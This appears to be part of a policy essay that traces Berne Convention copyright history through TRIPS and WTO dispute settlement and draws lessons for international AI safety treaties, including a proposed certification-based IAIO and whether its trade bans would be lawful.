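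A British commission considered retaliation in 1878. It pointed out that Americans protected their own authors and excluded everyone else's, and that their position would have been logical if they had no copyright law at all. The commission still advised against retaliating. By 1914 the British government had changed its mind and proposed an additional protocol, which eighteen states signed in Berne that March.

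The *1914 Berne Additional Protocol* allowed a member country to restrict copyright for works by citizens of any country outside the Union that failed to protect the member's authors adequately. Authors who lived in a member country were exempt, and nobody could lose rights acquired before the restriction. A member that retaliated had to notify the Swiss government, which would inform the other members.

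Even before the signing, Canada's justice minister doubted that the wording would work. American law protected British books well once they had met the printing rule, so a court might decide that the United States gave "adequate protection" and that the rule was only a condition for obtaining it. The Board of Trade put the question to the law officers, but the final text did not define adequacy.

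Members seem to have used the Protocol very little, though Canada went furthest. Its 1921 copyright law protected citizens of foreign countries that had joined both the Convention and the Protocol, according to a yearbook summary held by Statistics Canada, so Americans living in the United States did not qualify automatically. The Protocol applied to Canada from January 1924, according to WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories Berne Convention Canada*. But the American manufacturing clause lasted until 1986, so the threat did not achieve its main purpose. Retaliation also hurt the member that used it, since local publishers of American books depended on copyright too.

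An AI treaty could have a similar back door if a company from a non-member state could claim the treaty's benefits through a subsidiary in a member state. Members would then need a workable power to refuse such claims and some willingness to use it.

### A second treaty on easier terms

American exports grew after the First World War, and some copyright owners began to press for membership. By 1936 the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought the United States was probably the world's largest producer of literary and artistic works. The Senate had voted to ratify the Convention in April 1935, but it reversed the vote three days later because the bill to change domestic law had failed. Publishers and film producers feared that authors could use moral rights, which the Rome conference had added in 1928, to disrupt existing contracts.

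Diplomats then tried a separate treaty. In Rome in 1928, Berne members had called for a general agreement to bring together the Berne Convention and the copyright treaties of the American republics. The United States revived the idea in 1947 at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. A conference in Geneva adopted the Universal Copyright Convention (UCC) in 1952, and the United States ratified it in 1954.

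The UCC kept national treatment but set a lower minimum. Copyright had to last for the author's life plus 25 years, compared with life plus 50 under Berne. Countries that counted from publication could still do so if they gave at least 25 years. The United States, which then gave 28 years from publication with one renewal, could keep its system. Authors controlled translations for seven years, after which a state could license one if none had appeared in its language.

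The UCC also included a compromise on formalities. A state could keep requirements such as registration, deposit, fees and local manufacture, but it had to treat most foreign works as having met them if every copy carried the symbol ©, the owner's name and the year of first publication. A Paris publisher could secure American copyright with one printed line, without having the book typeset in the United States. The United States could still require registration before a lawsuit or for renewal after 28 years.

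Some Berne members might have been tempted to leave for the less demanding UCC, so the drafters added a *safeguard clause*. Between Berne members, the UCC did not apply to works from Berne countries, which kept Berne's higher minimum in force among them. If a country left the Berne Union after 1 January 1951, its works also lost UCC protection in Berne countries. If a member left to copy foreign textbooks more cheaply, its own authors would lose treaty protection in France and Britain unless it negotiated a separate agreement.

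In 1971 states lifted this penalty for developing countries as part of that year's concessions. To coordinate the two treaties, they also agreed that the new Berne text could not take full effect until France, Spain, Britain and the United States had accepted the revised UCC. The United States could therefore delay Berne's revision even though it was not a member.

Arpad Bogsch, director general of WIPO when it published its centenary history in 1986, called the UCC a "great setback" for the Berne Union. He pointed out that the leading Berne countries had opposed American requests for a shorter term and looser rules on formalities, then granted both in the UCC. He thought the members could probably have brought the United States into Berne by offering to negotiate in 1948. Bogsch had an institutional reason to dislike a rival treaty. Also, admitting the United States on those terms would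 have required lowering the Berne minimum or giving one member special treatment. A separate treaty let the members deal with the United States and keep their higher minimum among themselves.

### Why the United States changed its mind

The Copyright Act of 1976 removed one of the main obstacles by adopting a general term of the author's life plus 50 years, the Berne minimum. In 1978 a group of consultants at WIPO endorsed a protocol that would have let the United States join and keep its formalities for a limited period. WIPO shelved the plan a couple of years later, after the United States said it had a real chance of making its law fully compatible with Berne. Congress let the manufacturing clause expire in 1986.

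By then American companies were the ones complaining about piracy. Pirated cassettes made up 41 to 60 per cent of the market in Egypt and at least 90 per cent in Saudi Arabia, according to evidence Hatch cites from congressional hearings. Police in Singapore seized almost 400,000 cassettes in less than a year.

The estimates of total losses are less reliable. President Reagan said that in 1986 the entertainment industry might have lost more than $2 billion and the computer and software industries more than $4 billion. For the same year, Hatch gives a range of $43 billion to $63 billion for companies that sold copyrighted material. These estimates differ too much to rely heavily on either, but the United States almost certainly had far more to lose from copying abroad by then than in 1886.

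The United States was also losing influence over international copyright. In December 1983 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, which ran the UCC. It kept its rights under the treaty but lost its vote on UNESCO's copyright programme, and it had no vote in the Berne Union because it was not a member.

Other governments used the American absence from Berne against the United States when it pressed them on copyright. When American negotiators pushed Thailand to act against piracy, Thai officials accused the United States of hypocrisy. In talks with South Korea, the Korean delegation first asked about American efforts to join Berne. Clayton Yeutter, the US trade representative, told senators that foreign governments too often cited the American absence to resist changing their own inadequate laws. The Reagan administration also wanted copyright rules in the world trade talks that had begun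 in 1986, and joining Berne would let it present the convention's standards as the norm.

Joining the Berne Convention gave the United States copyright relations with 24 more countries at once. The practical gain was smaller, because American publishers could already obtain protection in Berne countries by publishing simultaneously in the United States and a Berne country. Membership made that protection automatic, and other governments could no longer use American non-membership as an excuse.

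### The minimalist Act of 1988

Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee on copyright, first introduced a broad bill that would have moved American law closer to the French idea of moral rights. Magazine publishers and others opposed it. After meeting copyright experts in Geneva and Paris in late 1987, Kastenmeier adopted what he called a "minimalist" approach, under which Congress would change only what the Convention clearly required. Reagan signed the Berne Convention Implementation Act on 31 October 1988. The table lists the Act's main effects, as Hatch describes them.

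| Subject | Law before the Act | Law after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice on copies | Required | Optional, but with advantages in court |
| Registration before suing | Required for all works | Required only for works of American origin |
| Music on jukeboxes | Compulsory licence | Negotiated licence, with a compulsory one if talks fail |
| Architectural plans | Protected but not named | Named in the statute |
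| Moral rights | No general right | No change |
| Works already out of copyright | Free to use | No change |

The last row was hard to reconcile with the Convention, which since 1886 had covered existing works still in copyright in their country of origin, though members could set conditions. Many foreign works had entered the American public domain only because their owners had not met American formalities, and the Act did not restore their copyright.

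Congress also declared that the Convention was not self-executing, so American judges could not apply it directly. An author could rely only on rights that already existed in American law. Congress made the declaration partly because it did not want courts to introduce moral rights based on the treaty alone.

Film directors wanted those rights. Steven Spielberg told the Senate that the Convention gave artists standing to object when others defaced their work. He dismissed the claim that American law already met the standard, saying no film fantasy was "as outlandish or as blatant". Studios and magazine publishers feared that writers and directors would use these rights to block ordinary editing.

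Congress sided with the studios and publishers. It decided that existing law satisfied the Convention and that the Act would neither expand nor reduce authors' moral rights. Supporters pointed to the copyright owner's control over adaptations, federal law against false claims of origin, and state law on contracts, defamation and unfair competition. Eight states also had statutes protecting some works of art. Bogsch helped by telling the visiting members of Congress that the United States did not need a moral rights statute to comply.

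Hatch presents this as the consensus of the international copyright community, but he was hardly neutral. During the hearings he introduced a draft amendment that would have stopped state courts from adopting the French model. Bogsch, for his part, had long wanted the United States in the Union.

The court cases Hatch describes give some support to Spielberg's view. In 1968 an artist asked a federal court to stop a magazine publisher from altering his drawings, although his contract did not forbid alterations. The court refused to read a ban into the contract and held that moral rights were not part of American law, except where other legal rights gave the same protection. The Convention, by contrast, protects an author's right to object to harmful changes even after the author has sold the economic rights.

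Congress gave visual artists limited moral rights in 1990. Other members could do little to press for more, since none had ever used the Convention's court procedure and the 1994 trade agreement excluded moral rights from its dispute process.

The last argument between the two houses was over registration. The Senate committee wanted to let copyright owners sue without registering their works first. It feared that other countries would cite the American rule to justify burdens on American authors, such as long waiting periods or compulsory translation. The House committee compared registration to a court filing fee and wanted to keep the requirement, partly because it helped the Library of Congress acquire new works.

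Congress compromised by exempting foreign works, so on this point the United States still treats its own authors worse than foreign ones. Legislators mainly wanted to avoid giving other countries an excuse to retaliate, and a burden on American works alone did not provide one.

### Patience or changed interest

The accession can look like a sign that patience and a bridging treaty worked. Donald Quigg, the acting head of the US Patent and Trademark Office, told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that the UCC was meant as "a bridge leading to ultimate adherence to Berne". The UCC did move the United States towards Berne by requiring it to accept a printed notice in place of local manufacture for most foreign books.

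But the United States didn't join Berne until 34 years after the UCC took effect. The UCC and simultaneous publication in Berne countries gave American publishers much of what they wanted abroad, which may have delayed accession by making it less urgent. After the United States left UNESCO, the UCC became less useful to it, which gave it another reason to join Berne.

A change in economic interests fits the broad pattern better. Congress began to protect foreign authors in 1891, as American writers became more competitive abroad, and the United States joined Berne when film, music and software companies were losing sales to pirates. Khan finds a similar pattern in China, which joined the Convention in 1992 and tightened enforcement as its own film industry became more profitable.

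Interest alone does not explain the timing, though, since Hull was already describing the United States as the largest producer in 1936, half a century before it joined. Exporters had to overcome opposition from printers who benefited from the manufacturing clause and from film and publishing companies that feared moral rights. These groups could look for allies in several congressional committees, and Hatch notes that a single senator could delay a copyright bill indefinitely.

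The earlier attempts help to separate the two explanations. The penalty threatened in the 1914 Protocol did not change what the printers stood to lose, and their clause survived. In 1935 exporters wanted to join, but the treaty also threatened film producers and publishers, and the Senate backed out. The United States joined in both 1954 and 1988, when exporters stood to gain and the terms required little of other American industries. Changed interests were probably the main cause, while lenient terms and a generous reading of moral rights made it politically possible to act on them. But this is one country's history, and the trade talks of the 1980s gave it another motive that earlier governments lacked.

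American companies came to want the treaty because foreigners were copying their products. A government that hosts lightly regulated AI developers would have a similar reason to join a safety agreement only if weak rules elsewhere were harming its own companies or citizens, for example through attacks on their computer networks. Lenient terms would make joining easier for such a government but would weaken the safety duties that other members wanted it to accept.

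## How trade law gave the copyright minimum an enforcement procedure, 1994 onward

When the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, it was already negotiating to bring copyright into trade law. The talks produced the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). TRIPS made most of the Convention's rules binding on members of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) and gave them a way to punish breaches by restricting trade.

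### The court that nobody used

For its first six decades the Convention had no procedure for disputes between states. According to Morris (2019), the Brussels conference of 1948 gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over these disputes, and the Stockholm conference of 1967 let states opt out. A state that opts out can neither sue nor be sued under the Convention.

In 2016 Dominica announced plans to bring the first case, against Brazil over a Brazilian singer's use of a popular Dominican song, but never filed it.

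The opt-outs only partly explain why countries did not use the Court. Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute*, a review of thirty years of cases, notes that neither the United States nor China had opted out when their dispute over Chinese copyright law arose in 2007. The United States could have gone to the Court but chose the WTO.

Governments had practical reasons to take copyright disputes to the WTO rather than the International Court of Justice. A government at the WTO can combine copyright claims with claims under other trade agreements, and the procedure is meant to be faster. The European Union can also sue there, whereas only states can appear before the Court. The main difference is what happens when a state ignores a ruling. The winner at the WTO can ask for permission to raise tariffs, while the winner at the Court can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, where China, Russia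 and the United States each have a veto.

### What TRIPS added to Berne

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often criticises copyright law, argues that governments defined copyright as a trade issue to gain access to trade sanctions. TRIPS fits this account, since it took most of its copyright rules from Berne.

Article 9 of the TRIPS Agreement (as reproduced by the legal database IPPT) requires WTO members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the 1971 text of the Berne Convention and with its appendix for developing countries. A state can therefore owe foreign authors the Berne minimum without having joined Berne. Article 9 excludes moral rights, so the United States did not face trade retaliation for its 1988 decision not to add them to its copyright law.

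TRIPS added protection for software and databases, as well as most-favoured-nation treatment, which WIPO notes is absent from Berne. If South Korea promises faster injunctions to American film companies, for example, it generally has to offer them to French ones too. Members may still apply the reciprocity that Berne allows, such as the comparison of copyright terms.

TRIPS added duties to enforce copyright inside each country. Members must let copyright owners sue for injunctions and damages, and let them ask customs officers to stop pirated imports. They must also make wilful piracy on a commercial scale a crime. Berne had left nearly all of this to national law. Ricketson points out that a footnote extends national treatment to enforcement, so a court may not give foreign owners weaker remedies than local ones. TRIPS doesn't require a government to spend more on enforcing copyright than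 on enforcing its other laws.

A government could not join the WTO and refuse TRIPS. Developing countries that wanted better market access for their textiles and farm goods had to accept the copyright rules in the same package. Rich countries had one year to comply and most developing countries had five. This bargain bypassed the division between rich and poor countries that had helped stall revision of the Berne Convention.

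The WTO also changed who could block a case. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel report took effect only if every government agreed, including the one that had lost. Governments adopted 96 of 136 reports. At the WTO, a report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the winner, which is unlikely to do so.

A complaint begins with consultations. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel of three trade experts, and the other side can block only the first request. The loser may appeal. If a member found in breach does not change its law within a reasonable period, the two sides can agree on compensation, or the complainant can ask to suspend some of its own obligations. For example, it could raise tariffs on steel in response to a copyright breach involving music. The retaliation must be equivalent to the complainant's loss.

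From 1996 to the end of 2025, members filed 45 complaints that cited TRIPS, 16 of them about copyright and related rights. Of the 45, the United States brought 18 and the European Union 11. Only 17 led to a decision on TRIPS, as governments settled most of the others or let them drop. The first complaint succeeded without a ruling. In February 1996 the United States complained that Japan did not protect older sound recordings, and Japan changed its law within a year.

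### The United States and music in bars

The 1998 Fairness in Music Licensing Act let many American bars, restaurants and shops play radio and television music without paying songwriters or publishers. It exempted restaurants and bars of less than 3,750 square feet, and larger ones if they used no more than six loudspeakers or a few televisions. The European Union challenged the law at the WTO in 1999 (case DS160).

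The panel applied the three-step test, which TRIPS had taken from Berne and widened to cover all the economic rights in copyright. It upheld an older, narrower exemption for small businesses that used ordinary home equipment, but found that the 1998 exemption failed the test. About 70 per cent of American restaurants, 73 per cent of bars and 45 per cent of shops fell within the size limits, so the exemption was hard to defend as a special case. WTO members adopted the ruling in July 2000.

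The two sides then asked three arbitrators to decide how much European copyright owners were losing each year. The EU put the loss at $25.5 million, and the United States put it at between $446,000 and $733,000. *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act* (Grossman and Mavroidis 2003) explains much of the difference. The EU counted what small restaurants and bars would have owed if all of them had paid for licences, while the United States started from what European owners had received before 1998.

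The arbitrators mostly followed the American method. The WTO's award, *United States* (2001), sets out their calculation:

1. They took the average yearly sum that the two largest American licensing societies had paid to European owners from 1996 to 1998.
2. They kept the 18.45 per cent that came from general licensing, which excludes broadcasters and concerts, and attributed half of this to bars, restaurants and shops.
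3. They removed the share for recorded and live music. This left $1.55 million a year for radio and television.
4. They estimated that 58.5 per cent of the businesses were now exempt, which brought the loss to $0.91 million.
5. They raised this in line with the growth of the American economy since 1997, to $1.1 million, or €1,219,900.

The award was about 4 per cent of what the EU had asked for. The arbitrators admitted that the figure might not be entirely accurate, because the licensing societies held much of the data. One society offered figures on condition that its lawyers could first check any public document, and the arbitrators refused.

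In January 2002 the EU asked permission to charge a fee on American copyright goods at its borders. The United States objected to the amount, and the two governments settled in June 2003. The United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for European music organisations, equal to three years of losses at the arbitrators' rate. The arrangement expired in December 2004, apparently without a further payment.

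Congress never changed the law. In December 2025 American diplomats were still promising to confer with the EU and Congress, according to *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2025), a transcript from the Office of the US Trade Representative. In July 2026, nearly 26 years after the ruling, the EU replied to another American status report that it would like to resolve the case as soon as possible, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service.

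A powerful member could therefore lose a case and keep its law by paying a small amount. The United States accepted the panel and the arbitration, and it paid. But because retaliation may only match the measured loss, Congress had no financial reason to oppose the restaurant owners who had lobbied for the exemption. An AI agreement with the same limit on retaliation would need arbitrators to calculate how much a skipped safety test had cost other countries, which might be nothing until the model caused serious harm.

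The United States also has a poor record of complying with other intellectual property rulings. In 2002 the WTO ruled against an American law on trademarks that Cuba had confiscated, in a dispute over a brand of rum. Thirteen years later, IP-Watch's *US Again Target of Complaints of Persistent Non-Compliance at WTO DSB* (2015) reported that Cuba, China and the EU were still asking for the law's repeal.

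Small countries have even less leverage. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations towards the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement*, a briefing on American compliance, lists the case as unsettled. Antigua could have let local firms copy American films, but that would have risked its relations with a much larger trading partner.

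### How China and Russia joined Berne

China and Russia joined the Convention under trade pressure before either belonged to the WTO. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the American government to investigate another country's trade practices and impose tariffs in response. A 1988 amendment, known as Special 301, added an annual review of countries that protect intellectual property poorly.

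In 1991 the United States opened an investigation of China and threatened tariffs on Chinese exports. The two governments signed a memorandum in January 1992 in which China promised to join the Berne Convention. China's membership took effect that October.

China did not immediately give its own authors all the protections it had promised to foreigners. Under regulations that took effect in September 1992, for example, foreign software owners did not have to register their programs, an exemption Chinese owners lacked. China removed much of this difference when it revised its copyright law in 2001, shortly before it entered the WTO. Berne's drafters had expected governments to find such a gap hard to defend at home, and in China it lasted about nine years. The WTO negotiations gave the government a separate reason to close it.

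Russia joined Berne in March 1995. It had promised to do so in a trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 1992 and gave Russian goods normal tariff rates. On joining, Russia declared that it would not protect foreign works already in the public domain there. This excluded most foreign books published before 1973, when the Soviet Union joined the Universal Copyright Convention. The declaration was hard to reconcile with Berne's rule on existing works, and Russia gave it up around the time it entered the WTO in 2012.

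Both countries had their own reasons to want copyright. Chinese publishers and filmmakers, for example, could gain from it. But each country joined within three years of a trade agreement that required it to, which suggests that access to the American market affected at least the timing. The United States had stayed out for a century when nobody could put comparable pressure on it.

Chinese factories were still producing pirated discs after China joined, so the United States threatened the country with tariffs again in 1995 and 1996. Both times, the two governments reached a last-minute agreement on enforcement.

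### China and works that failed content review

China's entry into the WTO in December 2001 gave the United States a legal procedure to use alongside these threats. In April 2007, after several years of talks, the United States filed a WTO complaint, DS362, over three parts of China's intellectual property law.

The first concerned censorship. China's copyright law denied protection to works whose publication or distribution was illegal, including works that had failed the government's content review. A film studio could not sue people who sold pirated copies of a film the censors had rejected. The USTR's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report* adds that this deprived copyright owners of a tool for stopping the production of copies in China for sale in other countries.

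China relied on Article 17 of Berne, which lets governments control the circulation of works. In its January 2009 report, *China* (WTO, 2009), the panel accepted that China could ban a film but held that a ban did not entitle the government to deny the film copyright. *WTO Issues Decision on US-China Copyright Dispute* (Mara and New, 2009) reported that denying copyright to banned films breached the Berne rules that TRIPS had made binding.

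The second complaint was about counterfeit goods that customs officers had seized. The panel found that China could not auction them after merely removing the false trademarks, but it rejected the American objections to giving goods to charity or selling them to the trademark owner.

The United States lost its third argument, which was that China let commercial pirates escape prosecution by allowing criminal charges only above certain thresholds, such as 500 pirated copies. The panel decided that "commercial scale" depends on the product and the market, and that the United States had not supplied enough evidence about either. China emphasised this part of the result, and IBTimes took its headline, *China says WTO report mostly rejects U.S. piracy case*, from the Chinese statement.

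WTO members adopted the report on 20 March 2009, and the two governments set a compliance deadline of 20 March 2010. In January 2010 China told the WTO that proposals to amend its copyright law and customs regulations were before the State Council, China's cabinet, according to IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US-China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010). The legislature deleted the offending sentence from the copyright law on 26 February, the government revised the customs rules in March, and the United States never asked the WTO for permission to retaliate.

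China changed its law within a year of losing to a rival, while the United States has kept its music exemption despite losing to an ally. Complying was easier for China, because the amended law still let the state supervise what people published. A studio could now sue over a banned film but still could not show it. To comply, Congress would have had to make thousands of businesses resume paying to play music. The contrast therefore does not show that China takes WTO rulings more seriously in general.

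The formal change also had a limited effect on piracy. IIPA, an alliance of American copyright industries, still describes piracy in China as "rampant" in its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026). It mainly blames restrictions on market access, along with slow court cases and gaps in the law, and asks the American government to keep China on its priority watch list. IIPA lobbies for stronger enforcement, so its description needs some caution. But its complaint about market access is plausible, since viewers who can't buy a film legally have more reason to look for a pirated copy.

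A WTO panel can read a statute and tell a government which sentence to remove, but it has no inspectors. In DS362, the panel could not establish from the American evidence whether China's thresholds for criminal prosecution let commercial pirates escape. AI safety duties would depend heavily on similar facts about enforcement, because a state could pass a good testing law and then overlook the companies that ignored it.

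### Appeals since 2019

The WTO's procedure no longer works as its members designed it. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members. Since 11 December 2019 it has had too few to hear a case, because the United States blocked new appointments. If a government loses before a panel and appeals "into the void", other members cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending, and so cannot authorise retaliation.

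In February 2026, the United States appealed to the WTO's non-functional Appellate Body after China won a case against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that on the same day the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the body's vacancies.

By 24 November 2026 the group had grown to 132 members and had failed for the 102nd time. The United States said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. At the same meeting it objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States imposed the tariffs under Section 301, the law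 it had used to press China on copyright.

Reform has made little progress. Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, calls it a "footnote" at the ministerial conference that ended in Cameroon in March 2026, and sees more of a future in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO members that join this 2020 arrangement agree to send appeals to arbitrators under the same article that the United States and the EU had used to price the music exemption. The EU and China belong to it, but the United States does not.

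The arrangement has already produced a TRIPS ruling between rivals. The EU challenged Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries, lost much of its case before a panel, and appealed. In July 2025 the arbitrators found that China's policy breached TRIPS. American diplomats responded that the ruling had the same faults as Appellate Body rulings, and quoted a participant in the arrangement who accused the arbitrators of "making up new rights and obligations".

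In February 2026 the EU asked for a panel in another patent case, over Chinese courts setting worldwide licence fees without both parties' consent. China blocked the request, which the rules allow it to do once. The EU raised the case again at a special meeting on 19 March (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026).

If the United States won the censorship case against China today, China could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The interim appeal arrangement would not prevent this, because it applies only between its participants and the United States is not one. The United States could block a ruling in the same way if it lost a new case over music in bars. The Berne minimum still binds both countries, but neither can count on authorised retaliation to enforce it against the other.

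Relations between the EU and Russia have broken down further. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia, citing its essential security interests. It refused to hold consultations with Russia over the EU's carbon border charge, and in July 2026 it opposed Russia's request for a panel on the charge. Russia decided in March 2022 that companies using certain patents without permission would owe nothing to owners from "unfriendly" states. Both remain in the WTO, but losing trade is a weak deterrent between states that have already cut most of it off.

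### How well treaties work in general

Evidence from fields other than copyright is not encouraging. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. The treaties covered trade and finance, human rights, the environment, humanitarian law, maritime matters and security.

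Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. In the other fields, the review found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. This supports the decision to move copyright into trade law and suggests that an AI safety treaty without enforcement would be unlikely to work.

The result may partly reflect which treaties governments choose to join, since they may accept strict enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. Most of the studies are observational and cannot fully separate a treaty's effect from states' reasons for signing it. They also cover only a tiny share of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, probably with a bias towards those whose effects are easy to measure.

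Trade treaties may also have succeeded partly because of their subject. A government that lowers its tariffs helps its own consumers, and its exporters gain when other countries do the same, so powerful groups at home want the agreement to last. Attaching a trade penalty to an AI safety treaty would not by itself create such groups.

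## Proposals for AI safety agreements since 2023

The proposal closest to the Berne pattern also relies on trade, but it makes market access a reward for regulating well. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check how each state regulates its AI companies. Members would stop trading AI products with states that failed the check. Rival proposals would pause or cap AI development, add AI rules to trade agreements or work through the United Nations, and some critics oppose safety treaties altogether.

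### Certifying states instead of companies

The plan depends on *jurisdictional certification*, an international body's finding that a state, not a firm, enforces the agreed standard. It would work in six steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards. The IAIO writes them with national regulators and companies, and updates them as the technology changes.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises its companies.
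3. The IAIO audits the state, checking both the text of the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it.
4. Certified states admit an AI product only if its supply chain involves no uncertified state.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. As a further option, a state must write these trade bans into its own law to be certified.

The bans are a form of *conditional market access*, which means letting products in only if their maker or home state meets the agreed standard.

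Suppose B, the lax state in the earlier examples, passes a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities but hires nobody to enforce it. The IAIO refuses to certify B. State A then blocks a chatbot made by a developer in B, and A's chipmakers stop shipping to B. The developer cannot regain access by passing a test of its own, so it has a reason to press B's government for a working regulator. A company that earns most of its money at home would have less reason to do so.

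Making enforcement a condition of certification addresses a common weakness of sanctions. A state that punishes another loses trade, so each government would rather leave enforcement to others. Under the plan, a certified state that kept buying from B would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would need more political will at the start. If a state with a large market left, other states might also drop their bans.

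They sketch three kinds of licence that the standards could require. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Companies that train large models would need a second, which would require them to show that their systems are secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

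National regulators would supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need access to their models. This protects trade secrets but limits what the IAIO can learn. To set a sensible training threshold, for example, it would need to know how efficient the latest algorithms are. A state whose companies had just made training ten times more efficient would probably not want to share that. If a state cannot afford a regulator, the IAIO could monitor its companies directly at the government's request.

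The plan leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because states would take longer to agree on rules for it. A state could therefore keep its certificate while its armed forces trained a dangerous model.

### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for air safety, audits how states oversee their airlines, and publishes the results. National regulators then act on those results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. States that fail can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries trained staff there.

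China's aviation law recognises foreign crew licences if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as the international minimum. This is mutual recognition based on a minimum standard, which removes much of the risk of accepting another state's approval.

The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also assesses whether a state's measures work in practice and publishes lists of states with weak controls.

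Trager and colleagues offer some evidence that these arrangements work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft and pilot training also improved over that period, and a country can comply with the recommendations without reducing money laundering much.

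The precedents show that rival states will accept outside audits when their airlines, ships or banks would otherwise lose business. But officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, whereas a user can download an open-weight model from an uncertified state without passing any checkpoint. The major powers also all want safe flights, but each may want its own AI companies to stay ahead.

### How close the plan comes to Berne

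Both arrangements set a minimum that states apply through their own law and allow states to go further, alone or in smaller groups. The table shows the main differences.

| Feature | Berne Convention | Certification plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the minimum covers | Rights of foreign authors | Safety duties of a state's own companies |
| Who checks compliance | Authors, by suing in national courts | The IAIO, by auditing states |
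| Treatment of outsiders | Protection if they publish first in a member state | Loss of market access and possibly of chips |
| How the minimum changes | Unanimous vote of the members | The IAIO revises its standards |

The plan corrects the main problem with copying Berne directly, because its minimum covers how a state treats its own companies.

The plan may also have an equivalent of the "back door" that American publishers used. Access depends on where a model is trained, so a company from an uncertified state could move its training to a certified one. This would do less harm than the back door did, because the company would have to follow the certified state's safety rules.

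The plan does not include a separate duty of national treatment. Existing trade law would impose that duty, and it could also make the import bans illegal.

### Whether the import bans would be lawful

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's agreement on trade in goods, requires both national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. A government may depart from these duties when necessary to protect life or health, as long as the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. A separate exception covers essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on services has similar exceptions. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set safety requirements for products and encourages them to follow international standards, which the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) could supply.

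In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that restrictions on AI imports and exports are, at first sight, compatible with these rules. They expect a WTO panel to apply a *necessity test*, which weighs four things:

- the importance of the interest that the measure protects
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

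They think protecting people from AI's dangers clearly counts as important. If the bans followed international standards and reduced the risks, they would probably pass.

This looks too optimistic for the strictest version of the plan, because the ban depends on a product's origin. A careful developer in uncertified B would lose access even if its model did well in tests, while a careless developer in certified A might keep it. B could argue that testing each model would be a less restrictive alternative.

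In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a similar ban, which the United States had placed on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. One objection was that the ban covered even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country was not certified. The United States then applied the ban more flexibly, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised version in 2001.

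Supporters of certification could reply that testing a finished model is a poor substitute for a regulator. A test cannot show whether the developer protects its weights from theft or reports its accidents. The IAIO could also let individual companies from uncertified states qualify by accepting direct monitoring. This would make the ban easier to defend but weaken the pressure on B's government, since B's best companies would no longer need their government to act.

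The ban's scope is also a problem. It would cover goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, which could include a car that engineers designed using an uncertified model. Customs officers could not tell from the car how it was designed. The ban would restrict a great deal of trade and might contribute little to safety, so it would do badly on two parts of the test. A ban on the models themselves would be more likely to pass.

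An IAIO run by a small group of allies might not help much either. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one open to all WTO members, so panels may give less weight to standards set by a body with restricted membership.

The security exception lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in listed circumstances, which include nuclear materials, military supplies, war and other international emergencies. *What Does Trade Have to Do with AI Regulation*, a commentary on digital trade rules from Bot Populi, calls the exception "extremely limited". *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* finds that the clause on military supplies has limits in governing goods with both civilian and military uses, and that the standard of proof makes bad-faith claims hard to review.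 A ban on selling chips to a rival's army would fit the exception more easily than a ban on importing a chatbot.

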